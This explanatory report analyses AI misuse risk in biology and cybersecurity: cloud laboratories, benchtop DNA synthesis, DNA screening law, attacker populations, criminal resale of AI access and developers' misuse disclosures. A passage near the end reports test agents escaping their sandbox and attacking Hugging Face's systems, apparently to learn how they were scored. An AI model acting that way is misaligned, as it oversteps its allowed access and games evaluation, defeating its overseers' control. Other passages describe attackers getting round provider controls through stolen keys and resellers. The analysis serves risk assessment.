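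Transcriptic, founded in 2012, called itself the first robotic cloud laboratory. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), it ran its experiments in enclosed units about the size of a parking space, each with about 20 devices. Carnegie Mellon University got the first university cloud laboratory in 2021, on a platform from the company Emerald. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that anyone with a laptop and a credit card could in theory use the equipment of a world-class laboratory through Emerald or Strateos, Transcriptic's new name.

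Becoming a customer is much harder in practice. The 2026 forum post *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* names only three main providers that sell to outside scientists: Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks. Strateos has been moving towards installing its software at clients' own sites, and Ginkgo had only just launched its service. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own software for describing experiments, and its staff work with new customers to get a protocol running. According to the post, this effort is worthwhile mainly for people who want to run the same procedure many times.

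The post responded to a podcast guest who had put the number of cloud laboratories at "dozens, maybe a hundred". RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management*, a page listing its research, describes an April 2025 study of 15 of them worldwide. According to the post, these laboratories exist, but most seem to be internal facilities that outside scientists can't hire. The smaller count is the relevant one for a safety argument because an attacker can't rent a drug company's private robots. The larger count still gives some idea of how many organisations could start accepting outside customers later.

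A customer also still needs to know something about laboratory work. Brockmann and colleagues point out that the customer has to define what the experiment should achieve and foresee where it might fail. Nobody stands beside the equipment to notice an early mistake, and robots can't yet perform some techniques. Experts interviewed for the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a regular review by the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), called cloud laboratories largely "monomodular", meaning that they automate particular workflows but can't handle the variety of tasks a human researcher can. Laboratories may also make little use of the robots they already own. The forum post *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go* says that visitors to almost any biology laboratory will see robots sitting idle.

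Brockmann and colleagues think people could probably misuse a cloud laboratory only in the development and testing stages of a weapons programme. Scaling up production and turning an agent into a weapon would remain significant hurdles, and they consider it highly unlikely that a cloud laboratory could produce military quantities unnoticed. They expect a state with a small research team and poor equipment to gain more than a lone amateur, the usual subject of the skill argument. The US Department of Homeland Security was more worried about secrecy in a 2024 report. According to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the department still saw access to laboratories as a hurdle but warned that cloud laboratories could let people develop weapons components stealthily.

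### What GPT-5 did with Ginkgo's robots

The skill argument also assumes that a language model gives its users information and leaves the physical work to them. A model that sends instructions to robots weakens that assumption. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes in detail the best-known test, a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo.

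The task was to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid mixture instead of in living cells. The product was a harmless fluorescent protein that researchers often use as a test. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each mixture. A program rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots combined the ingredients, kept the plates warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly each mixture glowed. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

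Over six rounds in six months, the system tested 29,527 different mixtures. (OpenAI and NTI cite 36,000, which is the total for the whole project.) The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

People did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that the robots followed, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and grew the bacteria that supplied the cell extract. The first results varied too much between identical copies, by more than 40% on some plates, so the staff changed several stock solutions to help the robots dispense them more accurately. The typical variation then fell to 17%. The headline cost figure came from small tubes, which the staff handled by hand. More than 40 of the paper's authors work at Ginkgo.

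The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Yields jumped in the fourth round, when the model first had internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the previous record. But Ginkgo had also just improved the DNA template and the cell extract. The study also had no comparison group in which human scientists, or a simpler optimisation program, designed experiments for the same robots.

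Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had fundamental design flaws. The error rate was low partly because a program checked the designs, and the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed because some would fail the check. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it demonstrated the result on only one protein and that laboratory work still needs experienced operators. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, it produced detectable amounts of nine.

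The study weakens the assumption that a model can only provide information, because GPT-5's decisions led directly to thousands of physical experiments. It is much weaker evidence that a novice could manage without laboratory skill. The robots measured, mixed and incubated liquids, but trained staff did the work with living cells, which was one of the tasks in the 2025 novice trial. Ginkgo's customers would be paying for the skill of its staff as well as the use of its robots.

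Newer models still struggle with planning. The benchmark *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests whether AI systems can design and write protocols for molecular cloning, the routine job of inserting a chosen piece of DNA into a carrier that cells will copy. GPT-6 Astra's pass rates ranged from 17% to 44%, depending on the measure and how much reasoning it did, and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol's ranged from 15% to 41%. Attempts at a protocol cost about $2 or less on average, so anyone could generate many, but most would be wrong. An expert might spot a correct one, but a novice would have to pay a cloud laboratory to try them, and its robots would carry out a faulty plan exactly as written.

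### Printing DNA at the bench

Most laboratories that need a particular piece of DNA order it from a company that makes it and mails it to them. Carter's 2023 report for NTI, *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, found that nearly all synthetic DNA came from such central providers, and that they screened their customers. A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make the DNA itself. Researchers buy one mainly to save time. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, a policy proposal from the Institute for Progress, mentions a machine from the company DNA Script that laboratories used for COVID-19 tests.

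According to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, benchtop DNA synthesizers have existed since the 1980s and used to make strands of about 50 letters. Newer ones, which use enzymes, can make up to 120, and the association expects this to rise. A typical gene is a thousand letters or more, so a user who wants one still has to join many short pieces correctly. That takes laboratory skill, so current machines do little to weaken the premise that most would-be attackers lack that skill.

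Benchtop DNA synthesizers matter more to another part of the safety argument, the claim that firms that make DNA to order would notice a dangerous request. A laboratory that prints its own DNA doesn't send those firms a request. NTI warned in 2023 that these machines could disrupt the market in which customers order from a select set of providers, making it harder to keep DNA synthesis from people who would misuse it. The manufacturer can screen buyers and build sequence screening into the machine. But a check at the time of sale covers only the buyer, and a laboratory may use the machine for many years afterward.

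A developer relying on DNA firms to screen orders needs to know what share of their DNA laboratories now make themselves, as well as the more often quoted figure of how long a sequence a benchtop machine can print. The firms will still see most of the orders that matter if laboratories use the machines only as a convenience for short test sequences. If the machines can print whole genes and laboratories switch to them, even perfect screening by the firms would cover only part of the market.

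### Hiring people to do the work

A contract research firm does laboratory work for clients, which range from large companies to start-ups with no laboratory of their own. Drug companies have used such firms for decades. The firms' human staff can handle unusual requests, notice when something has gone wrong and try again. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* therefore considers contract firms a greater concern than cloud laboratories for most sensitive work, which involves small, custom procedures rather than thousands of repetitions.

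Of the three services, contract research most directly replaces a missing skill, and it existed long before language models. The skill argument was never quite right that people without the skill would have to learn it, because they could hire a firm instead. The obstacle was that the firm's staff might ask what the work was for.

A contract research firm may not learn much about the purpose of a client's project, because clients often divide projects among several firms for ordinary commercial reasons. One firm may be better at making a protein and another at measuring its properties, and a client with a new drug may not want any supplier to know the whole plan. Each firm can honestly judge its own part harmless without knowing about the rest. Confidentiality is also so common that a client who explains little doesn't stand out. A firm can ask who will use the results and for what, but only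 someone with access to several firms' records could see the whole project, and the firms have good reasons not to share their clients' secrets.

The client still has to plan the project, judge the results and fit the parts together, and an AI model might help with those tasks. The model's advice would matter more as laboratory work became easier to hire out, just as help with breaking in mattered more in the ransomware example once backups became easier to reach. If paid help made a workable plan four times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, even after allowing for firms that refuse, the same planning advice would add four times as much risk.

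### Who checks orders and customers

If attackers can buy the lab skills they lack, a safety argument has to rely more on the sellers' checks. The DNA synthesis industry has the most developed checks. A provider compares each order with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. When it finds a match, it investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

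Gammack, whose company makes DNA, describes this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Many providers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have agreed on a common screening protocol, but he calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a provider that skips it may win the business. He wants Congress to require screening. His company would benefit because its rivals would have to bear the same costs, but he may still be right about the incentives.

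The consortium has said that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, though this is the industry's own figure and is several years old. Even if it is still accurate, the share of dangerous orders that get checked could be lower, because customers choose their providers and anyone with a reason to avoid checks can look for a provider that doesn't do them.

The databases are also incomplete. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts 63 regulated agents and toxins on the main US list and about 150 once export-controlled items are included. CSIS is concerned that AI tools may design sequences that don't resemble anything on a list. The checks could therefore become less effective even if no provider changes its practices. NTI reports that current proposals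 recommend exploring screening by function, which would look at what a sequence does as well as what it resembles.

Cloud laboratories have no equally established screening system. In a news feature carried by softnews, they say they review all planned experiments and can reject any that look illegal or dangerous. Philippa Lentzos, a biosafety expert at King's College London, says in the same feature that although the laboratories say they work only with trusted partners, they are also very keen to open up their market. Brockmann and colleagues doubt that the current limited screening would deter a motivated customer who could hide their identity and intentions. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* recommends that providers check experimental protocols as well as any DNA, since a protocol can reveal a purpose that the materials don't.

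### What the law requires

In the United States, a new DNA screening policy covers only scientists with federal funding, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NTI considers the system workable and wants Congress to extend it to everyone else. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026, would require DNA providers to screen orders and verify customers' identities. Analysts whom NTI cites object that the bill relies on comparing sequences with known threats. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements within the state.

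Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusually broad support for a federal screening law, from both parties and from the industry. She also sees obstacles, including deadlock in Congress and the risk that companies will shape the rules in their own favour. In her view, foreign providers might adopt American requirements to keep selling in the US, which could spread screening faster than diplomacy would. That would help only if the requirements applied to all buyers, because a foreign firm could otherwise keep a laxer service for customers without federal grants.

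The British government published screening guidance in October 2024 that asks providers to check both orders and customers but doesn't require them to. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make such checks compulsory in the European Union. A safety argument can't rely on that proposal until it becomes law and is enforced.

Export controls are already binding. The EU and its member states belong to the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate export controls on materials and equipment that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. The EU's dual-use regulation puts the group's lists into law. A European customer who sends a listed pathogen to a cloud laboratory outside the EU may need a licence, and so may a laboratory that sends a listed product back. Sending some technical data also counts as exporting. But Brockmann and colleagues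 expect much of what cloud laboratories produce to fall under an exemption for basic research, and find that start-ups are often unaware of their obligations. Export controls also do little when the customer and laboratory are in the same country.

The American bill, as NTI and Gammack describe it, applies to companies that supply DNA. Cloud laboratories and contract firms that work on material their customers send would therefore probably need separate rules.

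### The records that a hired laboratory keeps

These services may also make an attack easier to detect. A cloud laboratory's customers have to give a name, an affiliation and a means of payment, and the software stores every instruction, whereas someone who learns the techniques from videos and works in a private room may leave few records that others can see. In the softnews feature, the companies argue that full digitisation makes their customers' work easier to monitor than work in a traditional laboratory. New customers also have to discuss their protocols with the provider's staff, which gives an experienced biologist a chance to question them about the work.

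If providers check carefully, a developer whose estimate assumes that attackers work alone may therefore have overestimated the risk from those who hire help. Conversely, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) warned that automated laboratories could make it easier for nonspecialists to produce biological agents, depending on the safeguards the laboratories adopt. Providers' records can stop harmful work only if someone reviews them and recognises what they mean before the work is finished. They are most useful to investigators afterwards, though they may also deter some customers who know about them.

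Competition could weaken these controls. A provider with three large clients can interview each of them. If cloud laboratories become cheap and easy to use, they will have thousands of customers and a reason to replace interviews with an online form. The same change would then let more novices use these laboratories and remove one of the best checks on them.

### How far the premise has moved

By late 2026, cloud laboratories and benchtop machines had probably done little to expand what an untrained person could do alone. Such a person still faces the price, the provider's questions and the limits of the robots, and can do little with a short strand of DNA without laboratory skills. A well-funded group could buy laboratory work from contract firms before any of the recent advances, so a safety argument about such a group should never have relied on a lack of hands-on skill. It could still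 rely on the group's lack of specialist knowledge, which is the obstacle described in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

NTI's experts expect more change within two to five years. They think systems that design, test and retrain in a continuous automated cycle may eliminate the need for the laboratory expertise that now limits who can turn a computer design into a working biological system. They describe present cloud laboratories as inflexible, so this is a forecast about machines that nobody has built yet.

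| What to measure | Latest figure | Change that would weaken the skill argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud laboratories that outsiders can hire | A handful, early 2026 | Many providers competing for small customers |
| Cost of becoming a customer | Reportedly over $250,000 a year at Emerald | A price that an individual could pay |
| Work that robots do without skilled staff | Single workflows, with staff writing the protocols | Varied work from a customer's plain description |
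| AI success at planning cloning work | 15% to 44% on *BenchBench-Cloning* | Plans reliable enough to use without an expert's review |
| Length of DNA from a benchtop machine | Up to about 120 letters | Whole genes that need no joining |
| Share of DNA capacity whose owners screen | About 80%, by the industry's own older figure | A fall, or a growing share of DNA printed at the bench |

The most direct test would be to repeat the novice trial with the same kind of harmless tasks, but let one group spend a fixed budget on outside services whose owners had agreed to take part. Researchers could then compare how many novices finished with and without paid help. They could also record how often a provider asked what the work was for. Developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on this check, and the trial would give them their first measurement of it.

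## Who the attackers are and what AI tools they can buy

A contract laboratory or a capable AI model adds to the risk only if somebody wants to use it for harm. An estimate of misuse risk therefore has to include how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and how often they try. These figures are hard to measure, and they are also changing, partly because criminals now sell one another access to AI.

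### How an estimate counts attackers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by a SaferAI team, accounts for attackers' skill as well as their number and how often each one tries. It rates skill on a scale of "operational capacity" from OC1, amateur attempts, to OC5, the top-priority operations of institutions with strong hacking abilities. An attacker's level affects nearly every other figure in the estimates. Amateurs and state agencies differ in number, in the victims they choose and in how often they succeed, so a single count of attackers that mixes the levels is of little use.

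Motivation affects the estimate through how many people try, how often they try, and whom they target, rather than as a separate factor. A criminal who wants money can give up on a well-defended firm and try an easier one, while a spy ordered to get into one ministry has to keep trying. For biological weapons, motivation may matter more than anything else in the estimate. In Anthropic's August figures for novel weapons, it appears as the 1–10% chance that a well-resourced group makes an attempt.

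The number of accounts a developer has banned could be well above or well below the number of attackers, because several people can share one account and one group can hold several. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, describes one account that was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. It also describes 16 accounts that belonged to two linked units associated with Iranian security agencies.

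### The people between novices and experts

Attackers who can run other people's hacking tools and understand part of an attack, but get stuck at certain steps, both need a model's help and can use it. People who expect little harm from a model often overlook this group when they argue that unskilled people can't use its help and skilled people don't need it.

Some invented numbers show how much this group can matter. Suppose 1,000 people each make one attempt a year.

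| Group | People | Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Successes a year without AI | Successes a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 900 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Middle group | 90 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| Experts | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 7.7 | 15.8 |

The number of successful attacks doubles, and the middle group accounts for 7.2 of the 8.1 extra successes. The safety argument is almost right about the novices, who still fail nearly every time, and exactly right about the experts.

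In biology the middle group would include people with a science degree and experts in neighbouring fields, whom the 2025 laboratory trial left out.

The argument also looks doubtful for both low-skilled and high-skilled attackers. The SaferAI team found no consistent pattern of AI helping low-skilled attackers more than high-skilled ones, or the reverse, though that finding is based on estimates by human and simulated experts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that already built its own malicious software. The group used Claude to automate much of its work, including changing its tools whenever security products began to detect them.

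AI can save experts time even if it doesn't make them more skilled. If the ten experts in the table used AI to make two attempts a year instead of one, they would have five more successes a year on average, even if their chance of success at each attempt stayed at 0.5. The claim that skilled attackers don't need AI is about that chance and leaves out the number of attempts.

### What criminals can buy

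Much of the criminal trade in AI is in access to the same commercial models everyone else uses. In February 2026, Google reported that criminals and state-backed hackers struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones such as Google's Gemini. To use a commercial model from their own software, they need an access key, a code that identifies a paying customer. Companies often accidentally expose these keys in apps or public code, and thieves search for them.

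According to Anthropic, a thief can resell a stolen key, run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's name. One French-speaking political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, handled cases in 2026 in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million in total. These sums are what victims owed for computing, not what criminals charge one another.

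Low price is one advantage of open-weight models, but it matters less to an attacker with a stolen key, who doesn't pay for a commercial model either. Other attackers get access through fraud. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*, an account of Google's findings from May 2026, describes automated sign-ups and services that pool many accounts so that a ban on one barely reduces their access.

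Some sellers put their own name on somebody else's model. Google investigated a toolkit that its seller advertised as a custom, private AI for writing malicious software and fraudulent emails. The toolkit actually combined several commercial products, including Gemini, with open-source software. Google then disabled the accounts behind it.

A developer might argue that its model adds little marginal risk because criminals already have AI tools. But if those tools run on the developer's model, the developer has counted its own product in the baseline. Withdrawing access to the model would then take away the tools the developer counted as already available.

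With open-weight models, sellers can offer little beyond convenience, because versions without safeguards are already free to download. Attackers do use open-weight models. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes a Russian government-backed group whose malware sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model on a hosting service, probably with stolen access codes. In Mali, according to Anthropic, a consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the platform runs on local models and kept working after Anthropic banned him.

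Google also studied advertisements on English- and Russian-language criminal forums in 2025. Sellers offered help with fake images, malicious software, research and code. They advertised nearly every notable tool as useful for phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or money. Many developers offered a free version with advertisements and charged a subscription for extras such as image generation, as legitimate software companies do.

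Some of what sellers advertise is false. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. If so, even a user's own account of which model helped him may be wrong.

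Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since January 2026 the security company's researchers have seen more offers to hire or partner with people who can run AI on others' behalf. This hints that the tools don't work for everyone who buys them, because fewer criminals would need a specialist if they did. But a novice can hire a specialist instead of learning the skills, just as a group without laboratory skill can pay a contract firm.

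Software that lets AI carry out an attack with little supervision seems to have come mostly from outside this market. In February 2026, Google had seen a criminal advertisement for autonomous agents but no evidence that anyone was using them. By autumn, attackers were using free, open-source programs that security professionals use to test their own defences. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had been using one of these programs since at least August. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the bureau said the program lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. A developer that watched only the forums for a cheaper, better product might have missed this change.

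### What developers have disclosed

Developers can see some attackers that police and academics can't, because the attackers type their plans into the developer's product. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the group had Claude do most of the work itself, while people set the strategy and directed the final removal of data. The group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

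The campaign is evidence that skilled attackers have a use for AI. Anthropic suspected a state-sponsored group, which could presumably have hired people but wanted AI for its labour. By September 2026, Anthropic said that the same way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated, including lone individuals. A threat model from late 2025 that expected largely automated attacks only from states would have been wrong within a year.

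Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the possible damage. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 × 0.28).

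If that is right, a scale like OC1 to OC5 is a poor guide to how much help an attacker gets from AI. But the evidence is fairly weak, because Claude graded each actor's skill from the requests and tools they used, and a high score reflects Anthropic's judgement of the danger rather than measured harm.

How people used the model was a better guide. Most of the 832 accounts asked for help with preparation, and 560 of them worked on malicious software. Only 54 used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts.

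The individual cases in Anthropic's 2026 report don't fit the usual categories well. One Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions. These three people probably belong in the middle group, and would be hard to place in an estimate that divides attackers into amateurs and professionals.

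OpenAI also publishes such reports. The SaferAI team cites OpenAI's 2025 reporting when it describes a similar range of actors, from low-skilled individuals writing more convincing phishing emails to states developing more advanced malware.

### Scientists whose purpose is unclear

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes five biological cases. All five involve working scientists, several of them doing state-supported research, rather than the lone novice of the usual threat model. They worked in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service and reached Claude through resellers or disguised connections. Anthropic thinks the research could support biological weapons, but it does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it withholds the names of people, institutions and countries. Volz reports in the New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*)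 that the company could not determine whether the work was legitimate.

The scientists mostly asked for help with ordinary research tasks. One of them, who studied how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters kept that work off its stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help. In another case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox, which took about an hour.

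Two further cases involved toxins, and the filters let most of that work through. Anthropic says this was by design, because the filters are meant to stop novices from making known weapons. They did little to stop a different kind of attacker. Anthropic concludes that advanced biological help is safe to offer only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked.

Anthropic looked separately at 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company treats its cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models and get around its controls, not as a sign that an attack is near. In a risk estimate, the cases somewhat raise the estimated number of skilled people with access but add almost nothing to the estimated number who mean harm.

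Asking the scientists about their intentions might not settle the matter either. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic points out that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An estimate that counted only people who intended harm would have included the programme's leaders but left out most of its researchers.

### What detection hides

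Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because they had enough detail to classify each one. Both sets of cases over-represent people who used the model heavily or carelessly, and probably omit anyone who asked one useful question and left.

Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also say the number of people using AI for hacking is growing. That may well be true, but the make-up of a selected sample can't show it.

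A developer's safeguards can also change how much misuse it detects. Anthropic investigated a platform for biologists that used another company's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic would then see less of the platform's dangerous work, although the researchers were still doing it. A fall in detected misuse could therefore mean that attackers have moved to other models rather than stopped, and the developer would need information from its competitors to know which. Banning the platform's operator didn't solve the problem for long, since the operator was back within days.

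People who use a model on a company's servers leave a record. In 2025 an Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a program that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and Google used that information to disrupt the group's campaign. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machine doesn't give the developer this information. As open models improve, developers may lose the ability to count some of the attackers who once used their servers.

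The companies that publish these reports can also benefit from them. Google promoted its own AI defence product alongside its November 2026 report, and Anthropic sells access to models that defenders use. The cases can still be true, but some of the general claims go beyond what they show. Anthropic says that AI has "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between states and individuals, and that recent campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. These claims rest on the judgement of experienced investigators, who had no comparison group of similar attackers without AI.

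### AI agents that act without instruction

Threat models usually describe human attackers, but an incident in July 2026 is a reason to include AI agents too. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that experimental OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and used exposed credentials and software flaws to get into parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scoring them. Nobody had told them to attack the company. The usual limits on the number of attackers don't apply, because a developer can run as many copies of an agent as its computers allow, the copies don't have to be recruited, and prison doesn't deter them. Filters on customers' requests don't help, since no customer is involved. The attack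 also took place during testing, so a safety argument that begins at release would not have covered it. However, a developer can switch off its own agents, which it can't do with criminals. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for failing to provide adequate safeguards, an allegation the company rejects.

### When the population changes

The thousand invented attackers show why an estimate should keep the groups separate. Each row below changes one thing from the starting point.

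| What changes | Successes a year without AI | Successes a year with AI | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7.7 | 15.8 | 8.1 |
| 90 more people join the middle group | 9.5 | 24.8 | 15.3 |
| Police arrest half of the experts | 5.2 | 13.3 | 8.1 |
| AI lets the middle group make three attempts each | 7.7 | 33.8 | 26.1 |

If 90 more people join the middle group, the number of attackers grows by only 9%, but the model's marginal risk nearly doubles. A developer that had recorded only the average effect, a factor of about 2.05, would apply that factor to the new baseline of 9.5 successes and expect 19.5. The correct figure is 24.8, because the newcomers belong to the group that AI helps most.

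The arrests lower the total by 2.5 successes a year but don't change the marginal risk, because the model wasn't helping the experts. A developer could not take credit for that drop, but anyone who sets a limit on absolute risk should count it. If the police had arrested members of the middle group instead, both figures would have fallen.

The largest change comes from the number of attempts, and there was some evidence of it in 2026. Attackers used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) reports what the company calls its first sighting of attackers who had fully automated finding and exploiting software flaws. The attackers' system compares programs before and after a security update to find what the update fixed, then attacks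 sites that haven't installed it.

Most computer crime still needs no AI, though. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that attackers mostly go after "known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale. Even in the invented example, 7.7 of the 15.8 successes would have happened without AI.

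The figures on software flaws are hard to interpret. According to NTN24, disclosures of flaws and the number of exploits (methods of attack) nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers rose much less, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, until they reached 22 in August. This fits the view that AI mainly speeds up the use of known flaws. But some of the published exploits may not work. After two security updates in October, hundreds of supposed exploit demonstrations appeared, most of them probably written by AI, and defenders had to spend time checking them.

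The point that crime doesn't need AI supports a high baseline, but it doesn't show that AI adds little. Hultquist's remark is about methods, and criminals could keep all their old methods and still make three times as many attempts, as the middle group does in the last row of the table.

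## Defences that safety arguments count on

Three times as many attempts lead to three times as much harm only if defences keep stopping the same share of them. Safety arguments depend on that share, often without mentioning it. A developer that plays down its model's help with exploiting known software flaws assumes that people have fixed those flaws. A developer that doubts a novice's virus would spread far assumes that somebody would notice the outbreak and that doctors could treat it.

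### Where each defence acts

| Defence | What it lowers | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates that repair flaws | Chance of breaking in | Owners install them before attackers arrive |
| Monitoring of computer networks | Chance of finishing the attack unnoticed | Staff spot the intruder in time |
| Checks on DNA orders | Chance of getting the materials | Buyers can't easily go to a seller that doesn't check |
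| Outbreak detection | Harm per success | Somebody is testing where the outbreak starts |
| Vaccines, drugs and medical staff | Harm per success | Stocks suit the pathogen and reach patients |

In the ransomware example, the first two defences partly determine the chances of breaking in (0.2) and of locking the files unnoticed (0.5). The last two act after an attack has succeeded, so no test of a model or of a novice's laboratory skill can measure them. They still affect marginal risk, because it is proportional to the harm each successful attack does.

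### Days to attack and days to repair

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. The telecoms company Verizon reports each year on how quickly organisations repair them, and SecurityWeek and IT Brew give its latest figures. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted how many serious new flaws attackers used, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* gives Rapid7's figures on how soon attackers used flaws after disclosure. Mandiant measured how long intruders go unnoticed, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026).

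| Measure | Previous year | 2025 | Whose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to patch a listed flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days | Verizon |
| Share of listed flaws that organisations patched | 38% | 26% | Verizon |
| Listed flaws facing the median organisation | 11 | 16 | Verizon |
| Median time from a flaw's publication to CISA's listing | 8.5 days | 5 days | Rapid7 |
| Serious new flaws that attackers used | 71 | 146 | Rapid7 |
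| Median time an intruder goes unnoticed | 11 days | 14 days | Mandiant |

Organisations may be working as hard as before but facing more flaws. If the shares in the table applied to the median organisation, it patched about four listed flaws in each year (38% of 11 and 26% of 16 both come to 4.2). This is a rough check, because the shares cover all organisations together. Security Point Break (2026), which uses a wider count, reports that repairs rose by about 30% while the number of flaws found on organisations' systems rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million.

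Attackers' speed is harder to measure. Rapid7's interval ends when CISA lists a flaw, so it would also shrink if CISA listed flaws sooner. Mandiant estimates that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use was minus seven days in 2025, which means that attackers often struck before a repair existed. But the average would be the same if attackers used one flaw 60 days before its disclosure and two others 19 and 20 days after, which would give owners almost three weeks to repair two of the three. Faster patching helps only with flaws that attackers first use after disclosure.

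The Verizon figures cover only November 2024 to October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, so they predate the AI models best at finding flaws. Those models shorten the time attackers need. Maintainers of open-source software usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. The developer Anil Madhavapeddy argues in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) that AI agents can now turn small public clues into working attacks, so secrecy protects users for less time.

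AI can also make a minor flaw serious by helping people find a way to exploit it. The foundation behind PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, had known about one flaw since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol started looking on 30 July 2026 and found a way to exploit it by 11 August. The repair required major changes to PHP's core, so the maintainers didn't release it until 21 October, 71 days later, and that was a day earlier than planned because details had leaked. The article adds that the flaw might have stayed harmless without AI.

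### Early access for defenders

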